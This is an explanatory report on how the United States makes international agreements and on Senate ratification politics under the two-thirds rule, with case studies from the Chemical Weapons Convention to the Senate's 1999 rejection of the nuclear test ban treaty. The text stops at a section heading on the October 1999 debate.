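# US Senate Ratification Politics and the Credibility of American Treaty Commitments

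## How the United States enters international agreements

The United States Constitution sets out one procedure for making an agreement with another country, in which the president makes a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents far more often use one of several other procedures. Foreign governments can find this confusing, because some agreements bind the United States as soon as it signs them and others do not.

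### From signature to entry into force

An agreement that goes through the constitutional procedure is called an Article II treaty, after the article that sets out the procedure. The process starts in the executive branch. *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the State Department's internal manual, requires officials to get written authorisation from the secretary of state or a delegate before they open talks on any treaty or other significant agreement. Permission to negotiate does not include permission to sign. Diplomats know these rules as the Circular 175 procedure, after a departmental circular of 1955. Once the negotiators have a text, an American representative signs it. Signing an Article II treaty settles its wording but does not commit the country to perform it.

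The president then sends the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to its Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report it back with or without a recommendation, or take no action. An ordinary bill dies when the two-year Congress that received it ends. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty stays available from one Congress to the next until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to return it to the president. A treaty can therefore go unratified for decades without being voted down.

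If the treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification". The Senate cannot ratify a treaty, though people often say it has done so after this vote. Arthur Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, says in the U.S. Senate's interview *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process* that the Senate "has no power to ratify treaties". The Senate instead gives advice and consent, to which it can attach conditions. A reservation changes the treaty's legal effect for the United States, while an understanding or declaration records how the United States reads the treaty or will carry it out. Rynearson reasons that because the Senate may withhold consent for any reason, it may also set conditions for giving it. Adding a condition takes a simple majority, but the final vote requires two-thirds.

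The president ratifies a treaty after the Senate votes, and may decline to do so even if the vote is favourable. To ratify, the president directs the secretary of state to prepare an instrument of ratification, which includes most or all of the Senate's resolution and bears the Great Seal. In a treaty between two countries, the governments exchange these instruments. In a treaty among many countries, each government deposits its own with a depositary, usually an international organisation. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main written code on the subject, this exchange or deposit establishes a state's consent to be bound, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

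Even then, the treaty may not enter into force immediately, because its terms often require a minimum number of ratifications or ratification by particular countries. Once it is in force, each party must perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 of the convention no party can use its domestic law to justify failing to do so.

### What a signature requires

A signature on an unratified treaty still has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". This requires much less than complying with the treaty. Suppose two states sign a treaty for the return of looted paintings. Before ratification, the state that holds the paintings need not return them, but it may not burn them, because there would then be nothing left to return. Real cases are usually less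 clear. The convention does not define "object and purpose", so a signatory can often argue that an act conflicts with a treaty without defeating its object and purpose.

The duty is also easy to end. A state need only make clear that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 18 sets no notice period. But if the president says nothing, the duty continues, and because the Senate can keep a treaty indefinitely, the United States can remain under this limited obligation for decades. Article 18 also imposes the duty on a state that has ratified a treaty and is waiting for it to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

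The United States has signed the Vienna Convention itself but is not a party to it. It signed on 24 April 1970, and President Richard Nixon sent the convention to the Senate in November 1971, but the Senate has never consented. Many of the convention's rules still bind the United States through customary international law, the rules that bind states because states follow them as law. Secretary of State William Rogers, in a report to Nixon printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), described the Article 18 rule as "widely recognized" in customary law. The federal ocean agency NOAA likewise notes that the United States generally treats the convention as an authoritative restatement of custom. Rogers's statement is good evidence because the duty he described would fall on his own government. He did not discuss how much that duty requires in a particular case.

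### The routes around the two-thirds vote

Most US international agreements never go to the Senate for its consent. Article II treaties have made up less than 7 percent of the total since about the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). The rest are executive agreements, which bind the country without a two-thirds Senate vote. Lawyers classify them by the source of the president's authority.

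A congressional-executive agreement rests on a statute, which needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress can pass the statute before the talks, to give general permission, or afterwards, to approve a finished text. Advance permission is more common and dates from 1792, when Congress authorised the postmaster general to make arrangements with foreign postmasters. Agreements made this way can take effect very quickly. A State Department (2026) list of recent agreements includes an air transport agreement with Samoa that rests on three sections of existing federal law and entered into force on 2 March 2026, the day it was signed. Congress usually approves free trade agreements after the talks, which is slower. The United States and Peru signed theirs in 2006, and both houses approved it late in 2007.

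A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as commanding the armed forces and representing the country abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists recent examples, including a security agreement with Ukraine. Courts have said little about how far this power extends. Historically, sole executive agreements have made up a small share of US international agreements. In a study of agreements from 1946 to 1972, cited in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, 5.5 percent rested on presidential authority alone and 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute.

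The president can also make an agreement under an existing treaty if the Senate consented to a text that provides for follow-up arrangements. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an agreement on criminal jurisdiction over American troops in Japan, partly because the security treaty with Japan provided for it and senators knew the agreement was coming.

The United States also makes political commitments, which are not legally binding, can be concluded quickly and need no vote. They can address subjects as serious as those of any treaty. Examples include the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, which the United States and Iran signed on 17 June 2026, and a multilateral understanding on the military use of artificial intelligence. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department cited only the president's Article II authority for every such commitment in the department's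 published reports through July 2026.

For a foreign lawyer, the important distinction is between political commitments and binding agreements. Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is any written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". By that definition, the Samoan air agreement is as much a treaty as an arms control pact supported by ninety senators. A Brookings reference sheet on American practice (2020) likewise treats the binding forms as equal in status under international law and the choice among them as mainly a domestic question. A government also cannot easily escape an agreement by arguing afterwards that its own official used the wrong procedure. Under Article 46 of the convention, that argument works only if the violation was manifest and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance.

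Agreements with equal legal force can differ in how easily they are ended. The ALI Adviser notes that presidents often assert the authority to end executive agreements alone. Under the termination procedure in the State Department's manual, which also applies to treaties, officials prepare a memorandum that takes account of the relevant agencies' views, and the secretary or a delegate authorises the termination. The procedure does not include a vote in either house. A statute is harder to remove because only Congress can repeal it.

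| Route | Who must approve | Binding in international law? | Who can undo it on the American side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, then the president | Yes | Presidents claim the power to withdraw alone; its limits are in dispute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, before or after the talks, and the president | Yes | Presidents often claim the power to withdraw alone; only Congress can repeal the statute |
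| Agreement under an existing treaty | The president, within the authority the treaty gives | Yes | The president, in practice |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | The president or a successor |
| Political commitment | The president or officials acting for the president | No | The president or a successor, at any time |

The last column covers American law and practice. Whether a withdrawal breaches legal obligations to the partner depends on the agreement's exit terms and on international law.

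### When Congress must also pass a law

An agreement can bind the United States under international law without changing its domestic law. Some treaties, called self-executing, operate as law in American courts as soon as they are in force. Others need a domestic statute, called implementing legislation, to give them effect. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of certain Mexican nationals because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply, but Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. According to the reference site PolicyRisk, the Court held that a treaty that is not self-executing creates no judicially enforceable domestic law without legislation, and that a president cannot make it enforceable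 alone. The United States was still bound by its international obligation when Texas executed José Medellín that August.

Legislation matters most when a treaty is meant to regulate private people or companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to prohibit private persons from making or using such weapons, and in the United States only a statute can make private conduct a federal crime. Congress passed such a statute, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014) and overturned the conviction of a woman who had spread irritant chemicals where a romantic rival would touch them. An agreement that restricts private firms therefore has little effect until Congress acts, unless existing law already gives an agency the power to implement it.

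The State Department's manual lists eight factors to consider when choosing between a treaty and another type of agreement, including whether the agreement can take effect without later legislation. Since 2023, the department has also had to tell Congress, when an agreement enters into force, what new legal authority the agreement will require. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, found that nearly a third of the 311 agreements and non-binding instruments the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025 reached Congress late at some stage.

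### Whether ordinary majorities can replace the two-thirds

When Congress approves a finished agreement by statute, it can include the implementing law in the same bill, which is one attraction of using a statute instead of an Article II treaty. Since the 1940s, scholars have argued over whether the Constitution makes the two routes interchangeable, so that a president short of sixty-seven votes in the Senate could take the same text to both houses and win approval with simple majorities.

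Bruce Ackerman and David Golove made the best-known argument that the Constitution allows Congress to approve international agreements by majority votes in both houses, instead of by a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They published it in 1995, after Congress had approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way. They conceded that the founders had not designed this procedure, but argued that constitutional practice changed in the 1940s, when memories of the Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles were strong, the House was demanding an equal role, and the Senate gave way.

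Laurence Tribe replied the same year that this was an unsound way to interpret the Constitution. The text requires a two-thirds vote for treaties in the Senate, where every state has equal representation. Tribe argued that if simple majorities in Congress could approve the same agreements, the two-thirds rule would protect nobody, because presidents would submit to it only when they expected to win. He thought a change of that size required a formal amendment. John Yoo took a middle position in 2001. He accepted congressional-executive agreements on subjects such as trade, where the Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate. He would keep Article II treaties for matters beyond Congress's legislative powers and for those where the president and Congress hold competing powers, such as arms control.

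Oona Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, argued mainly from policy and history. She compared the lawmaking procedures of nearly every country and found almost no parallel to the American treaty rule, which she traced partly to the worries of slaveholding states. She also found that American practice matches neither side of the debate. Free trade agreements mostly go through both houses of Congress, human rights agreements go to the Senate as treaties, and investment agreements take either route for no reason she could identify. She proposed sending nearly all agreements to both houses. This would give the House a say, end the veto held by a small minority of senators, and give partner countries firmer promises, because the approving statute can make an agreement easier to enforce and can restrict unilateral withdrawal. People tend to forget her condition that Congress must approve the agreement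 after it is negotiated. Most congressional-executive agreements rest instead on a general permission granted in advance, which she did not consider an adequate substitute for a treaty.

The claim about firmer promises matters most to a foreign government, and it depends on Congress writing limits on withdrawal and on presidents respecting them. None of this fully answers Tribe's objection, since a better procedure may still be unconstitutional. Her position is safest on trade, because courts give weight to long practice that both branches have accepted, and weaker on security. Even Louis Henkin, who thought the two forms generally interchangeable, expected doubts if a president used the congressional route for "a major alliance or disarmament arrangement".

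No court has settled which international agreements must go to the Senate. Judges have dismissed challenges because the plaintiffs lacked standing or because the question was a political one. In 2026 members of the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, approved its *Tentative Draft No. 1* (2026), subject to amendments. Hathaway and the two other drafters write in their introductory note that the extent of this requirement is "unclear and contested", and that the political branches have mostly worked it out between themselves. In one such dispute, Rynearson recalled, a chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee threatened to stall the president's diplomatic appointments until the Senate received a particular agreement as a treaty.

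## What the two-thirds rule does to a treaty in the Senate

An Article II treaty must clear several hurdles before the Senate's final vote. The chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations must agree to take it up, the majority leader must find time for it on the floor, and the other senators must let the debate end. Outright defeats are rare. A study of the treaty process that the U.S. Senate printed in 2001 counted only three definitive rejections in the eighty years after senators defeated the Treaty of Versailles in 1920: a treaty of general relations with Turkey, a waterway treaty with Canada and membership of the Permanent Court of International Justice. Much more often, treaties that lacked support stayed in committee for years without a Senate vote.

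### From referral to the final vote

The Senate cannot consider a treaty until the president submits it. Only the Foreign Relations Committee may then recommend for or against it. Other committees have unsuccessfully asked to handle particular treaties, but they can hold their own hearings. The Armed Services Committee did so in 1979 on SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and issued a report opposing it.

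The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee decides which treaties get a hearing, and a treaty without one can wait indefinitely. Senators can offer a resolution to take a treaty away from the committee, but they seldom challenge a chairman this way. One objection delays the resolution by a day, under the precedents in *Treaties*, a chapter of the U.S. Senate's procedure manual. The committee's *Committee Membership* page lists James Risch, an Idaho Republican, as chairman. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, is set to replace him in January 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026).

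A favourable committee vote can also lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service, if a two-year Congress ends before the full Senate has finished with a treaty, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again. By then the committee may have a new chairman.

The majority leader decides when the Senate takes up a treaty. Opponents cannot filibuster his motion to take it up if he words the motion correctly, but they rarely need to, because a leader with a crowded calendar can leave the treaty off it.

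A simple majority on the Senate floor can amend a treaty's text, but the amended treaty takes effect only if the other country accepts the change. In 1978 senators amended the Panama Canal neutrality treaty to include an understanding about American rights that President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, had already reached. Dozens of governments will seldom agree to reopen a multilateral treaty, so senators usually put their demands in the resolution of ratification instead. Adding them there also takes only a simple majority. Tax treaties with Thailand and Brazil in the 1960s never entered into force because the Senate attached reservations that either the president or the other country would not accept. A majority that does not want to vote openly against a treaty can therefore stop it by attaching terms the other country will refuse.

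Debate continues until senators agree to stop or sixty of them vote for cloture, which limits further debate to thirty hours. The Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down a group of potent greenhouse gases, spent about ten months in the Senate. President Joe Biden submitted it in November 2021. According to the Senate's log, the committee reported it in May 2022, it reached the floor on 15 September, and senators voted 64–30 for cloture five days later. They approved it the next day, 69–27, after adding a declaration that China is not a developing country.

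A treaty with enough votes to pass almost always has enough for cloture, so a filibuster is more likely to delay it than defeat it. But floor time is scarce, so leaders like to move routine treaties by unanimous consent, which lets any single senator hold one up. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected for years to tax treaties because he thought they gave governments too much access to Americans' financial records. When the Senate finally voted on four of them in July 2019, none drew more than three votes against. The United States had signed the one with Switzerland almost ten years earlier.

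### Counting to sixty-seven

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. The threshold falls when senators are absent, because the Senate counts only those present and voting. With 97 voting, the treaty needs 65 votes. A senator who dislikes a treaty but does not want to defeat it can help it slightly by staying away.

| Treaty | Vote | Yes votes needed | Result |
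|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, March 1920 | 49–35 | 56 | 7 short |
| Panama Canal neutrality treaty, 1978 | 68–32 | 67 | 1 over |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 7 over |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 6 over |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | 5 short |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 69–27 | 64 | 5 over |

Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a contested treaty needs votes from both. In the Senate that convenes in January 2027, Democrats will have 56 seats, including two independents who caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), and Republicans will have 44. If President Donald Trump submits a treaty and every Republican supports it, he will still need 23 Democrats, about two in five. Each Republican who votes no raises that number by one. In the outgoing Senate, with 53 Republicans, he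 would have needed 14.

The election also means that Democrats will hold the committee chair and control the floor schedule, so they can block a Republican president's treaty without voting on it. In the same Senate, a Democratic president would have leaders from the same party and would need 11 Republican votes, but the next presidential term doesn't begin until 2029, after another round of Senate elections.

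### Why the framers wanted two-thirds

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, nine of the thirteen states had to approve a treaty. In 1786 John Jay, who ran foreign affairs for Congress, asked permission to give up American navigation of the lower Mississippi for a generation in return for trade with Spain. Seven northern states were willing, but five southern states refused because settlers to their west depended on the river. Jay could not conclude a treaty without nine states. Hathaway traces the treaty clause largely to this dispute. Requiring two-thirds of the Senate, where each state has two votes, let a region keep its power to block a treaty that sacrificed its interests.

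Most of the evidence suggests that the framers also meant the Senate, which originally had only 26 members, to help write the negotiators' instructions and advise the president during the talks. Governments of the time generally considered themselves obliged to ratify whatever their negotiators had agreed within their instructions, so a Senate that waited for the finished text would have had little say. Within several years presidents had stopped seeking detailed advice in advance. The Senate then claimed the right to change or refuse completed treaties, and the idea of obligatory ratification lapsed. Senators now mostly vote under the two-thirds rule on treaties that are already finished when they see them.

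In *Federalist* No. 75 (1788), Alexander Hamilton supported giving the treaty power to the president and the Senate together and leaving out the House, which he thought too large and changeable for diplomacy. But he was uneasy about supermajorities, and was glad that the two-thirds rule counted only the senators present. He warned that requiring more than a majority of any body tends to "subject the sense of the majority to that of the minority".

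Hathaway's comparison showed that few other democracies make treaties so hard to approve. Most countries approve treaties much as they pass laws. In Germany and France, important treaties need an ordinary statute. The British government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may then ratify it unless either house objects. Only the House of Commons can block ratification indefinitely by continuing to object. The Philippines is one of the few exceptions. Its constitution requires the votes of two-thirds of all senators, which is stricter than the American rule because absences do not lower the number of votes needed.

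Even if the Senate could approve treaties by a simple majority, they would face a harder test there than in a parliamentary system such as Britain's. In a parliamentary system, the government that signs a treaty normally leads the majority that must approve it, whereas an American president may face a Senate controlled by the other party. Many senators regard the Senate's independence as a strength. Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in the late 1990s, wrote in the preface to a committee volume that most legislatures give their governments' foreign policy a "rubber-stamp".

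### Approval at a price

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and allows inspections to verify compliance, met most of the obstacles a treaty can face in the Senate. President George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993, and President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Jesse Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in 1995. He wanted to abolish several foreign affairs agencies, and he held up the convention, an arms reduction treaty and a group of ambassadors until Democrats agreed to let his reorganisation bill advance. The committee reported the convention in April 1996. That September, with a vote days away, Clinton's election opponent Bob Dole came out against it, and the White House asked the Senate to postpone the vote. That Congress ended without a vote, so the Senate had to restart the ratification process in the next one.

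The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect for its first members. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes. The resolution carried 28 conditions. Senators had voted to remove five more, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. Clinton had also made promises outside the resolution. In the week before the vote, he announced that he would fold the government's arms control agency and its overseas information agency into the State Department, as Helms had wanted, but Helms still voted no. Clinton also wrote to Trent Lott, the majority leader, that he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other members used it to spread dangerous chemical technology, and Lott voted yes.

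New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads, took only eight months from signature to approval. Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who led the bargaining for his party, wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years. President Barack Obama also wrote to the Senate leaders that he intended to complete all four phases of a planned missile defence system in Europe. An amendment to strike the preamble's language on missile defence failed, 37–59. If it had passed, Russia would have had to agree to the new text. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December with 14 conditions. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, but Kyl, like Helms, voted against.

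In both cases the president made concessions to a leading opponent and did not get his vote, though the concessions gave less hostile Republicans a reason to vote yes. A treaty partner should look closely at who bears the burden of such concessions. Those for New START were paid for mainly from the American budget, and Russia received the treaty it had signed. Some of those for the chemical convention affected the other members. One condition barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, and the implementing statute of 1998 let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If every member claimed the same exceptions, inspections would be much less useful.

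Promises that help a treaty pass the Senate may not last as long as the treaty. The Obama administration cancelled the fourth phase of the European missile defence system in 2013, and any senator who had voted for New START because of Obama's letter on missile defence could not take the vote back.

### Defeat and indefinite delay

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities looked much easier to approve. It drew on American law, above all the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, and the committee's resolution declared that the convention would not be self-executing, so it would not by itself give anyone new claims in American courts. Dole, now 89 and in a wheelchair, came to the Senate floor to support it. On 4 December 2012, 61 senators, including eight Republicans, voted for it and 38 voted against, leaving it five votes short of two-thirds.

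Opponents argued that a United Nations committee of experts might use the convention to push for changes to American family law, and home-schooling groups warned that officials could override parents' decisions about disabled children. Supporters replied that the committee could only make recommendations. Before the election, 36 Republican senators, enough to block a treaty, had also signed a letter opposing a vote on any treaty, whatever its subject, between the election and the start of the new Congress. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention again in 2014, but the full Senate did not vote on it.

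The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets rules for shipping, fishing and the seabed, has never had a floor vote. In December 1979, while the text was still being negotiated, several senators criticised the draft rules on deep-sea mining and called their statements "instructions" to the executive branch. President Ronald Reagan rejected the finished convention in 1982. Negotiators then rewrote much of the mining section in a separate agreement, and Clinton sent both texts to the Senate in October 1994.

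Three months later Helms became chairman, and he did not advance the convention. Richard Lugar became chairman in 2003, and the committee approved the convention 19–0 in 2004, but the Republican majority leader did not schedule a debate. President George W. Bush publicly urged the Senate to act in May 2007, and the committee approved the convention again that autumn, 17–4, but the Democratic majority leader did not schedule a debate either. In 2012 the committee held more hearings, and military leaders and business groups supported the convention. After 34 senators declared their opposition, John Kerry, then chairman, did not call a vote.

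Over eighteen years, a hostile chairman, majority leaders from both parties and a bloc of 34 senators each helped to stop the same treaty. The United States had a provisional seat in the International Seabed Authority, which oversees mining in international waters, but the seat was available only while governments completed their approval. Because of the delay, the United States lost the seat on 16 November 1998 and became an observer.

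### Treaties presidents do not send

On 25 July 1997, while governments were still negotiating a climate agreement, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or that set new emission limits for rich countries without also setting scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. The resolution did not bind President Clinton, but it showed him and every other government at the talks roughly what the Senate would refuse.

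The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators adopted that December, set limits only for rich countries. The United States signed it on 12 November 1998, but Clinton said he would not send it to the Senate until important developing countries participated meaningfully, and he never did send it. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Because the Senate never voted on Kyoto, it does not appear in any list of treaties the Senate defeated.

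The Kyoto Protocol faced such strong objections in the Senate that it would probably have failed under a simple majority too, so it is a poor example of the two-thirds rule's effect, though people often use it as one. It is a better example of a president signing a treaty after the Senate had made its objections clear. Foreign governments could see without inside knowledge that the Senate might not approve it.

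Early advice from legislators can also help a treaty win consent. In June 1948 the Senate passed a resolution, written by the Foreign Relations Committee with the State Department, that encouraged the president to pursue collective defence arrangements. The North Atlantic Treaty followed within a year and won the Senate's consent. Forty years later Congress objected to a new convention on mining in Antarctica and asked for stronger environmental protection instead. Governments negotiated a different agreement, and the Senate approved it in October 1992. In both cases, unlike with Kyoto, the executive branch negotiated something close to what legislators had asked for.

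### What studies of delay have found

The Senate approves most treaties despite the two-thirds rule. Its 2001 study found that the great majority won approval within a reasonable time, often unanimously, and rejected the Senate's old reputation as a "graveyard of treaties." The high approval rate does not show the odds for an ambitious new treaty on a disputed subject, because presidents tend not to send treaties they expect to lose, and many of those they do send are routine agreements on tax or extradition.

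Political scientists have measured how long treaties wait as well as whether they pass. Glen Krutz and Jeffrey Peake (2009), in *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements*, combined records of treaties since the Second World War with case studies. They found that senators obstruct mainly by delay, and that Senate politics, including the views of the committee chairman, affect how long a treaty waits. They also argued that both branches accepted the shift to executive agreements because the Senate could not have handled so many agreements one by one, disputing the common view that presidents made the shift mainly to evade the Senate.

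Judith Kelley and Jon Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, found that, surprisingly, treaties were less likely to advance when the president had plenty of support in Congress. They argue that floor time and political favours used on a treaty are not available for legislation, so a president with a friendly Congress works on bills first. This fits the Senate's rules, under which unfinished bills expire at the end of a Congress but treaties remain pending. Their data cannot show directly what a president was thinking, but the finding gives reason not to assume that a treaty is safe because the president's party controls the Senate.

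Peake's later work puts more weight on party conflict. In *The Domestic Politics of US Treaty Ratification* (2017), he followed bilateral treaties from 1949 to 2012 and found that domestic politics affected even these mostly uncontroversial agreements. *Dysfunctional Diplomacy* (2023), his book on polarisation, describes presidents using the treaty process less and less. Clinton sent the Senate well over a hundred treaties in eight years, Obama sent 38 in eight, and Trump sent five in his first four. Part of this decline may reflect how many tax and extradition treaties the United States already had, but that effect is hard to separate from presidents' reluctance to ask for the Senate's consent.

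### Does the rule screen out bad treaties?

The best argument for the rule is that a treaty may outlast the government that made it by decades. If approval requires votes from both parties, the next president is more likely to belong to a party that helped approve it. The rule can also improve the text. American negotiators can truthfully tell their counterparts that a weak verification clause will not get through the Senate, and the 2001 study noted that the prospect of a vote may shape a treaty's content before the president submits it. Senators make a related argument about strength abroad. *The President, Congress, and Shared Authority over International Accords* (2017), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing transcript, includes an opening statement arguing that a president who acts without Congress weakens the country.

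Critics reply that a minority can block a treaty without objecting to the treaty itself. Helms used the chemical weapons convention to reorganise the State Department. The senators who opposed any treaty vote in late 2012 objected to the timing. The minority can also represent a very small share of the population. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators and had about 7 percent of the population of the fifty states at the 2020 census. That is an extreme case, since those states elect senators of both parties who seldom vote together.

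If a simple majority had been enough, the Senate would have approved the Treaty of Versailles in March 1920 and the disability convention in 2012. The Law of the Sea Convention might well have passed in 2012 too, but the Senate did not vote on it, so this is a guess. Kyoto would probably still have failed. The nuclear test ban treaty would still have failed in 1999, because it did not win even a simple majority. The screening argument is weakest on the Law of the Sea, because negotiators had already rewritten many of the mining rules that Reagan objected to, and a Republican president and senior military officers later supported the convention.

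## How the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 senators voting for it and 51 against. President Clinton had been the first leader to sign the treaty, three years earlier. It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. The day before the vote, 62 of the 100 senators had asked their leaders to postpone it.

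### What the treaty bans and when it takes effect

Members of the treaty promise never to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, so the new one mainly adds a ban on underground tests. It has no end date, and even the smallest nuclear explosion violates it. Weapons laboratories still keep a good deal of freedom. C. Paul Robinson, who directed Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, told senators that the laboratories could take warheads apart, remake old parts, adapt tested designs to new uses and run experiments in which the nuclear chain reaction dies out instead of growing (*Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, 1999).

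The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations to detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive particles from a blast. The negotiators' informal goal was for the network to detect any explosion of about one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, that the tester did nothing to hide. A member that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council vote for it. A member can withdraw if it decides that its "supreme national interests" require it.

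The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, have all ratified it. Under this rule, no government has to give up testing permanently while a nuclear-capable rival stays outside the treaty, but any one of the 44 can stop it from taking effect. When the Senate voted, 26 of them had ratified, including Britain and France (CBS News, 1999). Another 15 had signed but not ratified, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Even with US ratification, the treaty would have needed 17 more.

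### Two years without a hearing

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, along with six promises known as safeguards. He had announced them in August 1995, when he decided to seek a zero-yield ban, which allows no nuclear explosion of any size. Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, explained that he had relied on assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors that the country could maintain its weapons without tests.

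Under Safeguards A and B, the United States would support the laboratories and stockpile stewardship, a programme of inspections, experiments and computer simulations meant to replace testing. Safeguard C committed it to keeping the ability to resume tests, and D and E covered monitoring and intelligence. Under Safeguard F, if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a type of warhead they considered critical, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty to test it.

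Helms, who still chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Clinton in January 1998 that he would hold no hearings on the test ban until the administration had sent him two other agreements. These were the Kyoto Protocol, which Clinton was holding back, and a set of changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. Helms opposed both agreements, and he opposed the treaty changes because he wanted the United States to be free of those limits.

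The administration made little effort to get round Helms. Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of groups campaigning for the treaty, described the delay in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, called the test ban a top priority in January 1998, but the White House appointed no one to coordinate support for it. Officials concentrated on winning Senate approval for new NATO members. They also hoped that the Russian parliament would ratify START II, a nuclear arms treaty, so that they could send Helms the missile defence changes he wanted. The parliament did not act. Clinton's impeachment, the war over Kosovo and charges of spying at the weapons laboratories followed.

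In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to Helms asking for hearings. Helms wrote back to Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, suggesting that he ask the president for the two missing agreements instead.

### The vote count and the offer

Jon Kyl, who would later bargain over New START, had meanwhile begun asking colleagues privately how they would vote. He and a few allies started in the spring of 1999 and avoided senators who might reveal the effort. They prepared thick briefing books and arranged meetings with opponents of the treaty such as James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence and of energy. Kyl later said he had 34 votes against the treaty by 14 September, enough to block it. By the end of the month he had 42.

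Dorgan did not know about this count. He wanted the Senate to act before an international conference on the treaty opened in Vienna in early October. On 8 September he threatened to obstruct the Senate's other business until Trent Lott, the majority leader, brought the treaty to the floor. Lott warned that a treaty called up without proper thought could lose. Two weeks later Berger met the Democratic leaders, and they agreed to propose a non-binding resolution asking for hearings and a vote by the end of March 2000. According to Kimball, they discussed whether Lott might respond by scheduling a vote at short notice and thought it unlikely.

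On 30 September, Lott offered a vote on 7 October after ten hours of debate, and the Democrats objected. Helms said he was "absolutely astonished" that senators who had demanded a vote now refused one (*Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Congressional Record, 1999). He submitted a list of 14 hearings at which his committee had discussed the treaty. Judging by their titles, none was about the treaty itself. Several concerned India and Pakistan, one was on a nomination and another was on Iraq.

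On 1 October the Democrats accepted a second offer, which allowed more debate and a vote as early as 12 October. The treaty would go to the floor without a report from Helms's committee, and each party could propose one amendment.

After months of demanding a vote, the Democrats would have looked foolish refusing one. If the Senate did not act in 1999, the 2000 election would probably delay the treaty until the middle of 2001 or later. Joseph Biden said that if the treaty was going to die, he wanted the world to know who had killed it. Some Democrats also expected at least a majority to vote for the treaty, which they could use against Republicans in the campaign. Accounts differ on what the White House advised. Kimball describes the Democratic leaders as consulting it throughout. Terry Deibel, a professor at the National War College, wrote in a 2002 history of the episode in *Foreign Affairs*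 that White House aides told the leaders to turn the offer down.

### Twelve days in October

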